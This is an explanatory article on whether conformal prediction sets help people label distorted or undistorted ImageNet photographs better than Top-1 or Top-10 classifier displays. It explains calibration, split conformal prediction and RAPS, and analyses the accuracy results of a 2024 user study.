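# Why uncertainty displays from classifiers can help people on unfamiliar inputs but not on easy ones

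## Prediction sets, confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier scores every label on a fixed list for each picture. To help a person label the picture, a developer can show them the best-scoring label, a list of fixed length, or a prediction set, which is a list that gets longer when the scores don't clearly favor one label. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found that prediction sets helped people more than the other displays on hard, distorted images, but gave no advantage, or did worse, on easy ones.

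### Softmax scores and fixed-length displays

The scores come from the last layer of a neural network. For each label $i$ that layer produces a number $z_i$, which may be large or small, positive or negative. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive ones that sum to 1:

$$\hat p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A Top-1 display shows the label with the highest softmax score, and a Top-k display shows the k highest-scoring labels. The designer fixes k in advance, so a Top-10 list has ten entries whether the picture is sharp or badly blurred. Either display can also show the score next to each label.

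Softmax scores are scaled to between 0 and 1 like probabilities, but Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that this scaling does not tie them to how often the labels are right. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. In the example Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence.

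The networks that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident, meaning that their scores were higher than their accuracy. This is probably a result of training. The training loss keeps falling as the score of the true label approaches 1, so even after a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can lower the loss by raising its scores, which a large network has ample capacity to do. To correct the overconfidence, they recommended temperature scaling, which divides every $z_i$ by a single constant $T$ that the developer fits on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 flattens the scores and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them, without changing the ranking of the labels.

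*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer networks tend to be underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, so overconfidence is no longer the general rule on familiar images. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, was right on 86.2% of images and had a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for the Vision Transformer, an older and less accurate network. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's error to 0.016, which suggests that adjusting a single constant can correct most of the miscalibration on familiar images.

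Recalibration often doesn't help on unfamiliar images. Distortion raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the network families that Hekler and colleagues compared, although in the newer ones this partly cancelled their initial underconfidence. For one network, EVA, the recalibrated scores were worse than the original ones at the two most severe of five distortion levels. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models for satellite imagery, reports a calibration error of 0.400 under heavy cloud before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. This is to be expected, because the developer fits $T$ once, on clean images, which contain no information about clouds. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models and found that mixing a small number of unrelated images into the recalibration data partly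 fixed the problem. But better calibration on shifted data often came with worse calibration on familiar data. A score of 0.9 may therefore be much less trustworthy on a blurred photograph than on a clean one.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the softmax scores as they are. The developer instead checks, on held-out examples, how low the score of the true label tends to fall, and then shows every label that scores above that level. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the technique as free of any assumption about the model and nearly free of assumptions about the data. The most common version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe for classifiers that comes to four steps:

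1. Set aside $n$ labeled images that the classifier did not see in training. These form the calibration set.
2. Give each of them a conformal score, which is high when the classifier does badly. The simplest choice is $s = 1 - \hat p_y(x)$, one minus the softmax score of the true label $y$.
3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, sort the $n$ conformal scores from smallest to largest, and take the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$. The brackets mean "round up".
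4. For a new image $x$, put every label $y$ with $1 - \hat p_y(x) \le \hat q$ into the set $C(x)$.

The result comes with a guarantee:

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $X$ is a new image and $Y$ is its true label. A display's coverage is the share of inputs for which it contains the true label, so when $\alpha = 0.1$, the guarantee is that coverage will be at least 90%.

The proof assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this. The new image's conformal score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks among the combined scores. This holds however good or bad the softmax scores are. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee would survive even if the conformal scores were random noise. The prediction sets would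 still contain the true label as often as promised, but they would be useless because their labels would be chosen at random.

Suppose there are 19 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.1$. Then $(1-\alpha)(n+1) = 0.9 \times 20 = 18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest conformal score. If that score is 0.92, a label enters the set when one minus its softmax score is at most 0.92, which means its softmax score must be at least 0.08. The conformal score of a new image has 20 possible places in the ranking, and in 18 of them the true label is in the set, which gives the 90%.

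The classifier then scores three new images. On the first, the softmax scores are 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03. Only one label reaches 0.08, so the person sees a singleton set, a set with one label. On the second, the scores are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, so the person sees the five labels that score at least 0.08. On the third, a wrong label scores 0.93. The other labels share the remaining 0.07, so none can reach 0.08, and the person sees a singleton that looks just like the first one but does not contain the true label.

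The third image is consistent with the guarantee, which is an average over inputs and allows one miss in ten, wherever the misses fall. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Sets that always contain the true label for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. No method can guarantee the stronger property, coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for each particular input, without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Hullman and colleagues observe that applied papers nonetheless sometimes describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

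The average is also over possible sets of calibration images, so the long-run coverage for any one set is somewhat above or below the target. With 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target, it is typically between 88% and 92%. With the example's 19 images, it varies much more, and Angelopoulos and Bates's formula implies about a one in twelve chance that it is below 80%.

A Top-k list has a fixed length, so its chance of containing the true label varies, while a conformal prediction set varies in length to keep that chance, called coverage, steady on average. In the post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, Jessica Hullman suggests that varying the length is more likely to convey relative uncertainty, much as the width of a confidence interval does. A reader's comment under the post raises the concern that people may assume a single-label set is right at least $1-\alpha$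 of the time, which the coverage guarantee does not ensure.

### RAPS, and how an easy image gets a long list

Set length is informative only if the sets are short on inputs that the classifier handles well and longer on inputs that it handles badly. This property is called adaptiveness. The simple conformal score above is not very adaptive. Zhang and colleagues used a different one, Regularized Adaptive Prediction Sets (RAPS), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*.

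The simple score looks at each label by itself. RAPS goes down the ranked list of labels and adds up their softmax scores along the way. A label $y$ enters the set if

$$\rho_x(y) + u\,\hat p_y(x) + \lambda\,\bigl(o_x(y) - k_{reg}\bigr)^+ \le \tau$$

The first term, $\rho_x(y)$, is the total softmax score of all labels that rank above $y$. The second is the score of $y$ itself, multiplied by a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 that settles borderline cases. The third penalizes long lists by adding $\lambda$ for each place that the rank of $y$, $o_x(y)$, is beyond $k_{reg}$. The threshold $\tau$ comes from a calibration set as before, so the coverage guarantee still holds. With $\lambda = 0$ there is no penalty, and the method is the same as an older one, Adaptive Prediction Sets (APS).

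Adding up scores can produce a long list even when one label scores far above the rest. In another invented case, the top label scores 0.80 and twenty others score 0.01 each. The simple rule, with its cut-off of 0.08, gives a set of one label. APS with a threshold of 0.97, leaving out the random term, adds labels until the running total reaches 0.97, so the set contains the top label and 17 others. If the top label is right, the other 17 are wrong and don't help the person. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ from the sixth place on would shorten the list from 18 labels to 11 at the same threshold, though in practice the developer would recalibrate the threshold.

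The threshold is so high because the true label ranks far down the list for some calibration images. With 1,000 labels, most softmax scores are tiny and their order is close to random, so covering those images requires including many low-scoring labels. The penalty in RAPS is meant to prevent this. On ImageNet, with one network and a 90% coverage target, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured prediction sets averaging 19.7 labels for APS and 2.0 for RAPS.

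Their breakdown by difficulty shows the trade-offs of each method. Difficulty is the rank of the true label among the classifier's scores, so rank 1 means that the top label is right. Each cell below gives coverage and average set length for one network, again at a 90% target.

| Rank of true label | Images | APS (no penalty) | RAPS, λ = 0.01 | RAPS, λ = 1 | Simple score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
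| 1 | 15,668 | 95%, 5.2 | 96%, 2.5 | 98%, 2.0 | 100%, 1.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 2,578 | 78%, 15.7 | 80%, 6.0 | 86%, 3.6 | 81%, 2.6 |
| 4 to 6 | 717 | 68%, 31.7 | 70%, 9.7 | 64%, 4.4 | 23%, 3.0 |
| 7 to 10 | 334 | 63%, 41.0 | 60%, 11.6 | 0%, 4.5 | 0%, 2.9 |
| 11 to 100 | 622 | 55%, 57.8 | 26%, 14.7 | 0%, 4.6 | 0%, 2.7 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 81 | 23%, 96.7 | 0%, 19.1 | 0%, 4.7 | 0%, 2.4 |

The simple score reaches 90% coverage by including the true label for every image where the top label is right and for almost none where the true label ranks below third. Its sets hardly grow as the images get harder. APS covers a fair share of the hard images, but its sets average five labels on images where one would have been enough. RAPS lies in between, at a point set by $\lambda$. The best compromise depends on the purpose. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) uses the simple score because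 APS and its relatives aim for coverage on each input and therefore produce larger sets.

The length of a prediction set also depends on how sharply the classifier concentrates its scores, regardless of how hard the image is. In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024), lowering one network's temperature from 1.3 to 0.5, which sharpens the scores, cut its average set from 20 labels to 5. Dabah and Tirer (2024) found in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* that ordinary temperature scaling, which improves calibration, tends to make adaptive sets larger. So a long set can mean that the image is hard, or only that the classifier spreads a little probability over many labels.

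Some easy images in the labeling study received long lists of labels. Zhang and colleagues set a coverage target of 95%. Of the 16,390 undistorted images they classed as easy, 2,962 received more than one label, and the median length of those lists was five.

### Unfamiliar, hard for the classifier, hard for the person

Everything so far assumes that new images resemble the calibration images. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the classifier's training and calibration data. Covariate shift, the most relevant kind of change here, occurs when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its label stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a diagnostic model calibrated on MRI scans, half from infants and half from adults, and then deployed where 5% of patients are infants. Zhang and colleagues produced their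 shift artificially by blurring photographs or covering them with synthetic snow or frost, which left the correct labels unchanged but made the images unlike any in the calibration set.

Covariate shift breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. A weighted version of the method restores it if the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become, but the developer won't know this for a distortion that nobody foresaw. Coverage then has to be measured, and it depends on how the distortion changes the softmax scores. If the scores spread over many labels, the sets get longer and may well still include the true label. But the network may instead put 0.93 on a wrong label, as it does for the third image of the worked example, and then the set can be short and leave out the true label.

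"Unfamiliar" describes where an input comes from, not how hard it is. An input can be hard for the classifier but not for a person, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty for the classifier by cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax score of the true label. They called an image easy if its loss was at most 0.72, which means a score of about 0.49 or more for the true label, and hard otherwise. Difficulty for people refers to their unaided accuracy, which is how often they are right with no display.

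An image's familiarity does not determine how hard it is for the classifier. Glass blur, the most damaging distortion in the study, cut the accuracy of the top label from 82% to 29%, but 3,385 glass-blurred images still met the standard for easy. Another 3,333 images were hard even though they were undistorted.

Images that are harder for the classifier are also not always harder for people. Zhang and colleagues divided the distorted images that were hard for the classifier into those with shorter prediction sets and those with longer ones. Without any display, people labeled the images with shorter sets correctly 23.6% of the time and those with longer sets 52.2% of the time. The classifier did worse on the images with longer sets. Its ten best labels included the correct one for only 20% of them, compared with 60% of the images with shorter sets. Each group contained just ten images, so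 the size of the gap may depend a good deal on which images were included. Still, the results show that a classifier can fail on an image that half the people who look at it recognize. Those people have much less to gain from a list of labels than people who cannot tell what they are looking at.

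## The experiment that found the pattern

Zhang and colleagues ran their study online and presented it in 2024 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Participants labeled photographs with no display, a Top-1 display, a Top-10 display, or a RAPS prediction set. Each person worked under only one of these four conditions, so the study compares different groups of people looking at the same pool of images.

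### The images

The photographs came from ImageNet, and the classifier was a Wide Residual Network, a type of image network introduced in 2016. To produce OOD images, the researchers tested 15 kinds of distortion and kept the five that most reduced the accuracy of the classifier's top label. Besides glass blur, they kept defocus blur (which reduced accuracy to 52%), snow (51%), frost (43%) and zoom blur (38%).

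They then divided the images by difficulty, using the cut-off on the classifier's loss given earlier, and by the length of the prediction set. They classed each set as shorter or longer by comparing it with the median length for images of the same difficulty with the same distortion. A "shorter" set in one group could therefore contain more labels than a "longer" set in another. The "shorter" sets averaged 30 labels on hard distorted images, while the "longer" sets averaged 19.5 on easy undistorted images.

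Dividing the images by distortion, difficulty and set length gives eight groups. The researchers picked ten images for each group, 80 in total. In every distorted group, each of the five distortions supplied two images. The researchers handled singletons separately because these one-label sets are almost the same as a Top-1 display, and most easy undistorted images had one. They first took images whose sets were close to the median length for their group, then added singletons back in proportion to how common they were. They also checked the candidates by hand and dropped photographs with an obviously wrong official label, a caption that gave the answer away or no clear main object.

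Equal groups make it easy to compare kinds of images, but a classifier in use would receive a different mix. The choice of images also favored the sets, which contained the right label for 95% of the distorted test images, compared with about 80% of all the images with those five distortions.

### The task

Each participant labeled 16 images in random order. Four were undistorted, one from each undistorted group, and 12 were distorted, three from each distorted group.

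The Top-1 display showed the label, its softmax score and an example photograph of that label. The Top-10 display was a table of labels and their softmax scores, ranked by score. The prediction set was a three-column grid of labels in the same order, but it varied in length and omitted the scores. In both the Top-10 and prediction set displays, hovering over a label showed an example photograph.

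Participants could answer with any of the 1,000 labels. They could type a word and choose from a dropdown menu, or search for a keyword in a tree of categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. In that tree, "minivan" comes under "automobile". People with a display could also click on one of its labels to see the neighboring labels in the tree. They could therefore still answer correctly when the display lacked the right label, but they had to recognize the object and then find ImageNet's name for it.

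Participants earned $4 plus $0.25 for each correct label, up to $8. A running total stayed on the screen, so an attentive participant could presumably tell whether the last answer had been right. Over 16 images, they might have formed a rough idea of how reliable the uncertainty display was.

Participants probably did not know the coverage level. Zhang and colleagues describe two pages of instructions, one on the layout and the bonus and one with short videos. The published videos cover the search tools and how to explore the predictions, and the researchers do not report telling anyone about the 95% coverage target. If so, people in the prediction set condition saw lists of very different lengths with no explanation of why the length varied. The study therefore can't show how people would use a set that came with a stated guarantee, and the researchers leave open whether people would misread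 such a guarantee as they misread confidence intervals.

The researchers recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and assigned 150 to each condition. All were adults under 66 living in the United States, with English as their first language and no vision impairment or colorblindness. The researchers excluded one person from the group with no display and analyzed data from the other 599. Jessica Hullman, one of the study's four authors, calls the task "a little contrived" in a blog post. She says that she would rather have studied medical decisions, but that it is hard to get access to physicians. She adds that people who label images for machine learning do sometimes get help from a model.

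### The statistical model

Zhang and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance. They modeled the probability $p$ that a person labels an image correctly with a Bayesian logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{display} \times \text{shift} \times \text{difficulty} \times \text{size} \times \text{trial} + (\text{trial} \mid \text{person})$$

"Shift" is whether the image is distorted, "size" is whether the sets are shorter or longer, and "trial" is the image's position among the 16. The multiplication signs mean that the model includes each factor and every combination of factors, so it estimates a separate accuracy for every display in each of the eight groups. The last term allows people to differ in skill and in how much they improve or tire over the trials. The researchers' only departure from their plan was to widen the priors, the starting assumptions of a Bayesian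 model, because the model did not converge with the original ones.

The statistical model has a term for each person but none for each image. Each participant saw three images from each distorted group, so each display received about 450 answers per group, or about 45 per image. That is enough to measure how people respond to those photographs, but the model's 95% intervals do not reflect how the results might change with ten different ones, so they are probably too narrow as a guide to hard or easy images in general.

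### Accuracy

The second column of the table gives the percentage of images for which each display (Top-1, Top-10 and prediction set) contained the right label. The last four columns give the percentage of right answers. A dash marks a value that Zhang and colleagues plot but don't state.

| Images | Right label in Top-1, Top-10, set | Average set length | No display | Top-1 | Top-10 | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
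| Undistorted, easy | 100, 100, 100 | 11.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Undistorted, hard, shorter sets | 40, 100, 90 | 8.0 | – | 55.6 | 64.5 | 74.2 |
| Undistorted, hard, longer sets | 50, 90, 90 | 51.1 | – | – | – | 52.8 |
| Distorted, easy | 100, 100, 100 | 16.6 | about 38 | 89.6 | 85.7 | 79.5 |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 0, 60, 90 | 30.1 | 23.6 | 16.9 | 36.3 | 45.1 |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 10, 20, 90 | 90.8 | 52.2 | 40.9 | 30.1 | 51.1 |
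| All undistorted | 72.5, 97.5, 95 | 20.3 | 53 | 74 | 76 | 73 |
| All distorted | 52.5, 70, 95 | 38.5 | 38 | 59 | 59 | 63 |

The paper's text gives average lengths of 2.6 and 19.5 for the two groups of hard undistorted images, but those figures are for the easy ones. The lengths in the table match the averages in Hullman's post.

On easy distorted images, people were least accurate with the prediction set of the three displays. They were right 79.5% of the time with the set (95% interval 75.1% to 83.6%), 85.7% with the Top-10 display (81% to 89.6%) and 89.6% with the Top-1 display (85.5% to 93.4%). The classifier's top label was right for all of these images, so a person who always accepted it would have scored 100%. People fell short of that with every display, and by about twice as much with the set as with the Top-1 display.

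The set's score of 79.5% covers all of these images, for which the sets averaged about 17 labels. The shorter half averaged 5 and the longer half 28. Zhang and colleagues find the low score puzzling because they use the average of 5, which is fewer than the Top-10 display's ten labels, and both displays always contained the right one. Over all these images, though, the set was on average somewhat longer than the Top-10 display, and it lacked scores, which makes the result less surprising.

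On easy distorted images, people were 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate with the set than with the other displays, but roughly 40 points more accurate than with no display. People with no display labeled 38% of all distorted images correctly and 38% of the hard ones, which implies that they also labeled only about 38% of the easy ones correctly. So the images that were easy for the classifier were no easier than the hard ones for unaided people.

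The set display did best on hard distorted images with shorter sets. People using it were right 45.1% of the time (41% to 51.6%), compared with 36.3% for the Top-10 display (31.4% to 41.3%), 23.6% for no display and 16.9% for the Top-1 display. The Top-1 label was wrong for all ten of these images, so people who saw it could be right only by rejecting it. They did somewhat worse than people who saw no label, which suggests that a wrong suggestion kept some participants from an answer they would otherwise have found. The set display's advantage over the Top-10 display is less certain than its advantage over the Top-1 display, because the intervals for the set and Top-10 displays just overlap. Accuracy with the set display was also only half of the sets' coverage, so people often failed to pick the right label when the set contained it.

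For images with longer prediction sets, people did about as well with no display. Those shown a set, which averaged 91 labels, were right 51.1% of the time, and those with no display were right 52.2% of the time, a difference well within the uncertainty. Accuracy was 40.9% with the Top-1 display and 30.1% with the Top-10 display. The set beat both only because those displays lowered people's accuracy. The researchers suggest that it might be better to withhold predictions for such images.

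Of the two groups of hard distorted images, people shown the set were slightly more accurate on the group whose sets were three times as long. This doesn't show that long sets do no damage, because the two groups contain different photographs, and people found those with longer sets much easier even without the set. Compared with no display, the benefit of the set fell from about 21 points in the group with shorter sets to nothing in the group with longer ones. The experiment did not vary the length of the set for the same image, so it can't separate the effect of a longer set from the effect of an image that people already recognize.

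The set lost on the easy distorted images but did well on some undistorted ones, so distortion alone does not explain its advantage. On hard undistorted images with shorter sets, people were right 74.2% of the time with the set (66.5% to 81.3%), 64.5% with the Top-10 display (56.4% to 71.7%) and 55.6% with the Top-1 display (47.2% to 63.7%). Each participant saw only one image of this kind, so these estimates rest on about 150 answers per display. On hard undistorted images with longer sets, accuracy with the set fell to 52.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on familiar images a set beats the fixed displays only if it is short.

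These differences mostly cancelled out over all undistorted images, where the three displays were within three points of each other. The set came last at 73%, about the same as the classifier's top label alone. On distorted images, the set led with 63%, against 59% for both fixed displays, and all three improved on the classifier's 52.5%.

The four-point lead depends on the mix of images. Half of the distorted images in the study were hard. If the accuracies in the table held and hard images were still split evenly between shorter and longer sets, the prediction set would do better than the Top-1 display on distorted images overall only if more than about 34% of them were hard. To do better than the Top-10 display, it would need more than about 29% to be hard. A developer who expects unfamiliar inputs would also need to know what share of them will be hard for the classifier.

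### How the authors describe the result

Zhang and colleagues softened their account of the result over time. In early versions of the abstract, they wrote that prediction sets "excel at assisting humans" in labeling OOD images, and their lab's project page kept that wording. In a later version, they wrote that the sets "offer some advantage" and limited the claim to "the setting that we studied". In her post, Hullman describes accuracy on OOD images as "slightly higher" with prediction sets than with the fixed displays.

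The later wording fits the numbers better, because the modest four-point lead across all distorted images combines a loss on the easy ones with a gain on the hard ones. According to both versions of the abstract, the advantage is also greatest when the set is small. That is true in comparison with the Top-1 display, where the lead on hard distorted images was 28 points with shorter sets, which still had about 30 labels, and 10 points with longer ones. But the lead over the Top-10 display grew from 9 points with shorter sets to 21 with longer ones, because the Top-10 list rarely contained the right label for the images with longer sets.

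### Distance from the right answer

Calling a minivan a truck lowers accuracy as much as calling it a teapot, so the researchers also counted the steps between the chosen label and the correct one in the WordNet tree. A correct answer has a distance of 0, and the largest distance in the data was 27. The average distances include correct answers, so they partly reflect accuracy.

On easy distorted images, the order was the same as for accuracy. The average distance was 1.35 steps with the Top-1 display, 1.67 with the Top-10 display and 1.89 with the prediction set. On hard distorted images with shorter sets, it was 4.23 with the prediction set, 4.78 with the Top-10 display, 5.67 with no display and 6.22 with the Top-1 display. The intervals for the prediction set and the Top-10 display overlap, so the set's lead over the Top-10 display is weaker on this measure too. With longer sets, people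 with the prediction set and people with no display again did about equally well, averaging between 3 and 3.7 steps, compared with 4.40 for the Top-1 display and 4.99 for the Top-10 display.

On hard undistorted images with shorter sets, people with the Top-1 display were right about as often as people with no display, but their answers were closer to the right one on average, at 1.80 steps compared with 2.44. A wrong label from the right part of the tree may have helped them, for example by pointing to the right kind of vehicle. On distorted images with shorter sets, people with the Top-1 display were slightly further from the right answer than people with no display, perhaps because the wrong labels came from more distant parts of the tree.

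Zhang and colleagues also note that when people used prediction sets on hard distorted images, their answers were closer to the right label with longer sets (3.4 steps away) than with shorter ones (4.2 steps), although their accuracy was similar. They suggest that the extra labels may give people clues, and they call the effect small. But among people with no display, who had no list to give them clues, the distance fell even more between the same two groups of images, from 5.67 steps to less than 3.7. The more likely explanation is that people found the images with longer sets easier to recognize.

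### Time and willingness to pay

Participants took about 20 minutes on average to label all 16 images. Those with the Top-10 display or the prediction set took slightly longer than those with the Top-1 display or none, but the extra time was small relative to the gain in accuracy over no display. Most of the images in a session were distorted and half were hard, so total session times can't be used to tell whether the prediction set slowed people down on the easy images and saved them time on the hard ones.

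At the end, the researchers asked participants how much they would pay, from $0 to $8, to use the same kind of display for another 16 images. On average, people offered $1.84 for the Top-10 display, $1.78 for the prediction set and $1.70 for the Top-1 display. These groups had earned $0.88, $0.98 and $0.86 more in bonuses, respectively, than the group with no display. All three groups offered about twice the extra amount they had earned, and the Top-10 group offered the most even though the prediction set group had earned the most.

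Zhang and colleagues see weak evidence here that people undervalue prediction sets relative to the other displays. The evidence is weak because the average offers differ by only 14 cents and their intervals overlap almost entirely. Each participant had also used only one display and could not know how many images they would have labeled correctly without it.

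## First explanation: the set keeps the right answer when the top prediction loses it

The simplest explanation is that people are more likely to give the right answer when the display includes it. On the experiment's distorted images, the sets included the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 70% for the Top-10 lists. On the undistorted images, the Top-10 lists included it slightly more often. If this explanation is right, the sets should help people more than the Top-10 lists on distorted images but not on undistorted ones, and overall the results fit that prediction.

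### Splitting accuracy into coverage and choice

Let $c$ be a display's coverage, $s$ the chance that a person picks the true label when the display contains it, and $r$ the chance that they find it when the display does not. Their accuracy $A$ is then

$$A = c\,s + (1-c)\,r$$

For example, if a display includes the right label for 80% of images, and people pick the right label for 60% of those images and 10% of the rest, they are right 48% + 2% = 50% of the time.

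Some earlier designs remove the second term. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022), the expert has to choose a label from the set, so $r$ is zero and accuracy is $c\,s$. Participants in the image-labeling experiment could give any label, so $r$ can be above zero, though its contribution to accuracy may be small. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) cites a large study in which people could also answer from outside the set. Those participants gave the correct label when the set lacked it less often than they missed it when the set contained it.

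If $r$ is the same for two displays, the set's lead over a Top-k display has two parts:

$$A_{set} - A_k = (c_{set} - c_k)(s_k - r) \;-\; c_{set}\,(s_k - s_{set})$$

The first part is the accuracy gained from the set's extra coverage. The second is the accuracy lost if people find it harder to pick the right label from the set than from the Top-k display. Zhang and colleagues don't split accuracy this way, so the estimates below apply the formula to their published averages, which have wide intervals and are based on ten images per group.

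On easy distorted images, every display always contained the right label. With $c = 1$, the first part is zero and $s$ equals the accuracy, which was 0.90 with the Top-1 display, 0.86 with the Top-10 display and 0.80 with the set. The classifier's top label was already right for these images, so longer lists only added wrong labels that people could choose. Coverage therefore explains why the set had no advantage here, but not how much worse people did with it.

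On hard distorted images with shorter sets, coverage was 0 for the Top-1 display, 0.6 for the Top-10 display and 0.9 for the set. Because the Top-1 label was always wrong, the accuracy of that group, 0.169, is a direct measure of $r$. Using it for the other two displays gives

$$s_{10} = \frac{0.363 - 0.4 \times 0.169}{0.6} \approx 0.49 \qquad s_{set} = \frac{0.451 - 0.1 \times 0.169}{0.9} \approx 0.48$$

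So people picked the right label about half the time when it was displayed, whether they had ten labels to look through or about 30. The set's extra coverage raised accuracy by 9.7 points and its slightly lower $s$ lowered accuracy by 0.9, leaving it 8.8 points ahead of the Top-10 display.

The two values of $s$ may not be as close as they look. The intervals for accuracy allow $s$ to be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.58 for the Top-10 display and from 0.44 to 0.55 for the set. The estimated effect of coverage also depends on the choice of $r$. If people who saw a list without the right label did as well as people with no display (0.236), coverage would account for 6.4 of the 8.8 points. If they never found the right label, coverage would add 18 points and the longer list would lower accuracy by 9. Coverage has the larger effect under any of these assumptions.

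*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants kept a shortlist of three labels while working with an AI. The experiment limited how often the AI could undermine a right answer that the person already had, and how often it could fail to supply one that the person lacked. When the second limit was stricter, people recovered the right answer more often. Since the shortlists always had three labels, their length can't explain the improvement.

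If the set's advantage comes from coverage, it should be smaller on a typical sample of distorted images than it was in the experiment. Across all the test images with the five distortions, the Top-10 lists contained the right label about 70% of the time, the same as in the experiment, but the sets contained it only about 80% of the time. The set's coverage lead was about 9 points rather than 25. With the values of $s$ and $r$ above, that lead would add about 3 points of accuracy instead of 8, which would erase most of the set's four-point overall lead.

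The results for hard undistorted images with shorter sets don't fit this explanation. People were right 74.2% of the time with the set and 64.5% with the Top-10 display, even though the Top-10 lists always contained the right label and the sets missed it for one image in ten. Coverage alone would predict slightly lower accuracy with the set. People must have picked the right label at least 71% of the time when the set contained it, even if they always found it when the set missed it. These sets averaged eight labels, so it isn't obvious why choosing from them would be so much easier than choosing from ten. The estimates for this group are imprecise, so the difference may be partly chance.

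### When the right label adds nothing

On the hard distorted images with longer sets, people were right 51.1% of the time with the set and 52.2% with no display, even though the set contained the right label for nine of the ten images.

Comparing a display with no display shows why. If $u$ is people's unaided accuracy, then

$$A - u = c\,(s - u) + (1-c)(r - u)$$

A display that contains the right label helps only to the extent that $s$ is higher than $u$. For the images with longer sets, $u$ was 0.52 and $s$ must have been between 0.46 and 0.57, whatever the value of $r$, so seeing the right label in the set gave people no improvement. For the images with shorter sets, $s$ was also about a half, but $u$ was only 0.24, so people picked the right label about twice as often when the set contained it as they would have by themselves.

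*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) assumes that a set containing the true label cannot mislead an expert who would have been right without it. If that were true of these participants, $s$ could not be lower than $u$, and it would be higher if the set helped anyone who would otherwise have been wrong. A set of 91 labels may have helped almost nobody, or it may have helped some people and distracted about as many others. The experiment can't show which happened because different people worked with and without the set.

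The Top-10 lists, which lowered people's accuracy on these images, contained the right label for only two of the ten images. For the other eight, people found the right label at most 38% of the time, a limit that assumes they never picked it when it was listed. Lists without the right answer seem to have kept people from finding it themselves because of how they relied on the display. The set's coverage spared them most of that harm but did not raise their accuracy above what they could achieve unaided.

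### What a set is worth to someone who already knows

Decision theory has a standard way of putting a value on information, which Hullman and colleagues apply to prediction sets. Suppose a person has to choose an action $a$ without knowing the state of the world $S$, here the true label, and suffers a loss $L(a, S)$ that depends on both. A signal $V$, such as a prediction set, is worth the amount by which it lowers the best attainable expected loss:

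$$\Delta = \min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,S)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[L(a_{opt}(V),S)]$$

The first term is the expected loss from the best single action for someone who knows only how common each state is. The second is the expected loss when that person also sees the signal, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the best action, $a_{opt}(V)$. The difference is the most that the signal can reduce the expected loss for someone who starts with only that knowledge, and real people may use it less well.

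Suppose a blurred photograph shows one of four dog breeds, each equally likely. Someone who has to guess has a 3/4 chance of being wrong. A display that always shows two breeds, one of them right, lowers that chance to 1/2. The display doesn't help someone who recognizes the breed, because their chance of being wrong is already zero.

Suppose a person can narrow a photograph down to A or B, or to C or D, but no further. Their expected loss is 1/2. If the classifier has the same weakness, its sets are always {A, B} or {C, D}, and the person learns nothing new from them. If it instead confuses A with C and B with D, its sets are {A, C} or {B, D}. A person who has narrowed the photograph down to A or B and sees {A, C} knows that it is A. Their expected loss falls to zero, a reduction twice as large as for someone with no idea. The sets have two labels and full coverage in every case, so how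 much they help depends on what the person already knows.

Hullman and colleagues consider a person who can see the image and knows exactly how the features of images relate to labels. This person can already work out the probability of every label. The classifier computes its prediction set from the same image, so seeing the set changes none of those probabilities. Anyone who expects prediction sets to help people must therefore believe that those people don't fully understand how features relate to labels. Hullman and colleagues also point out that it makes little sense to leave the final decision to people who have no such understanding.

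This fits the main contrast among the hard distorted images. The set added 21 points to accuracy where only a quarter of unaided answers were right, and nothing where half were right. It also explains why every display raised accuracy by more than 40 points on easy distorted images, which unaided people labeled correctly only about 38% of the time. But unaided accuracy is only a rough measure of what people know. A person who recognizes a dog may still need a list to find the name of the breed, and some wrong answers in the experiment were probably failures to match an object to one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

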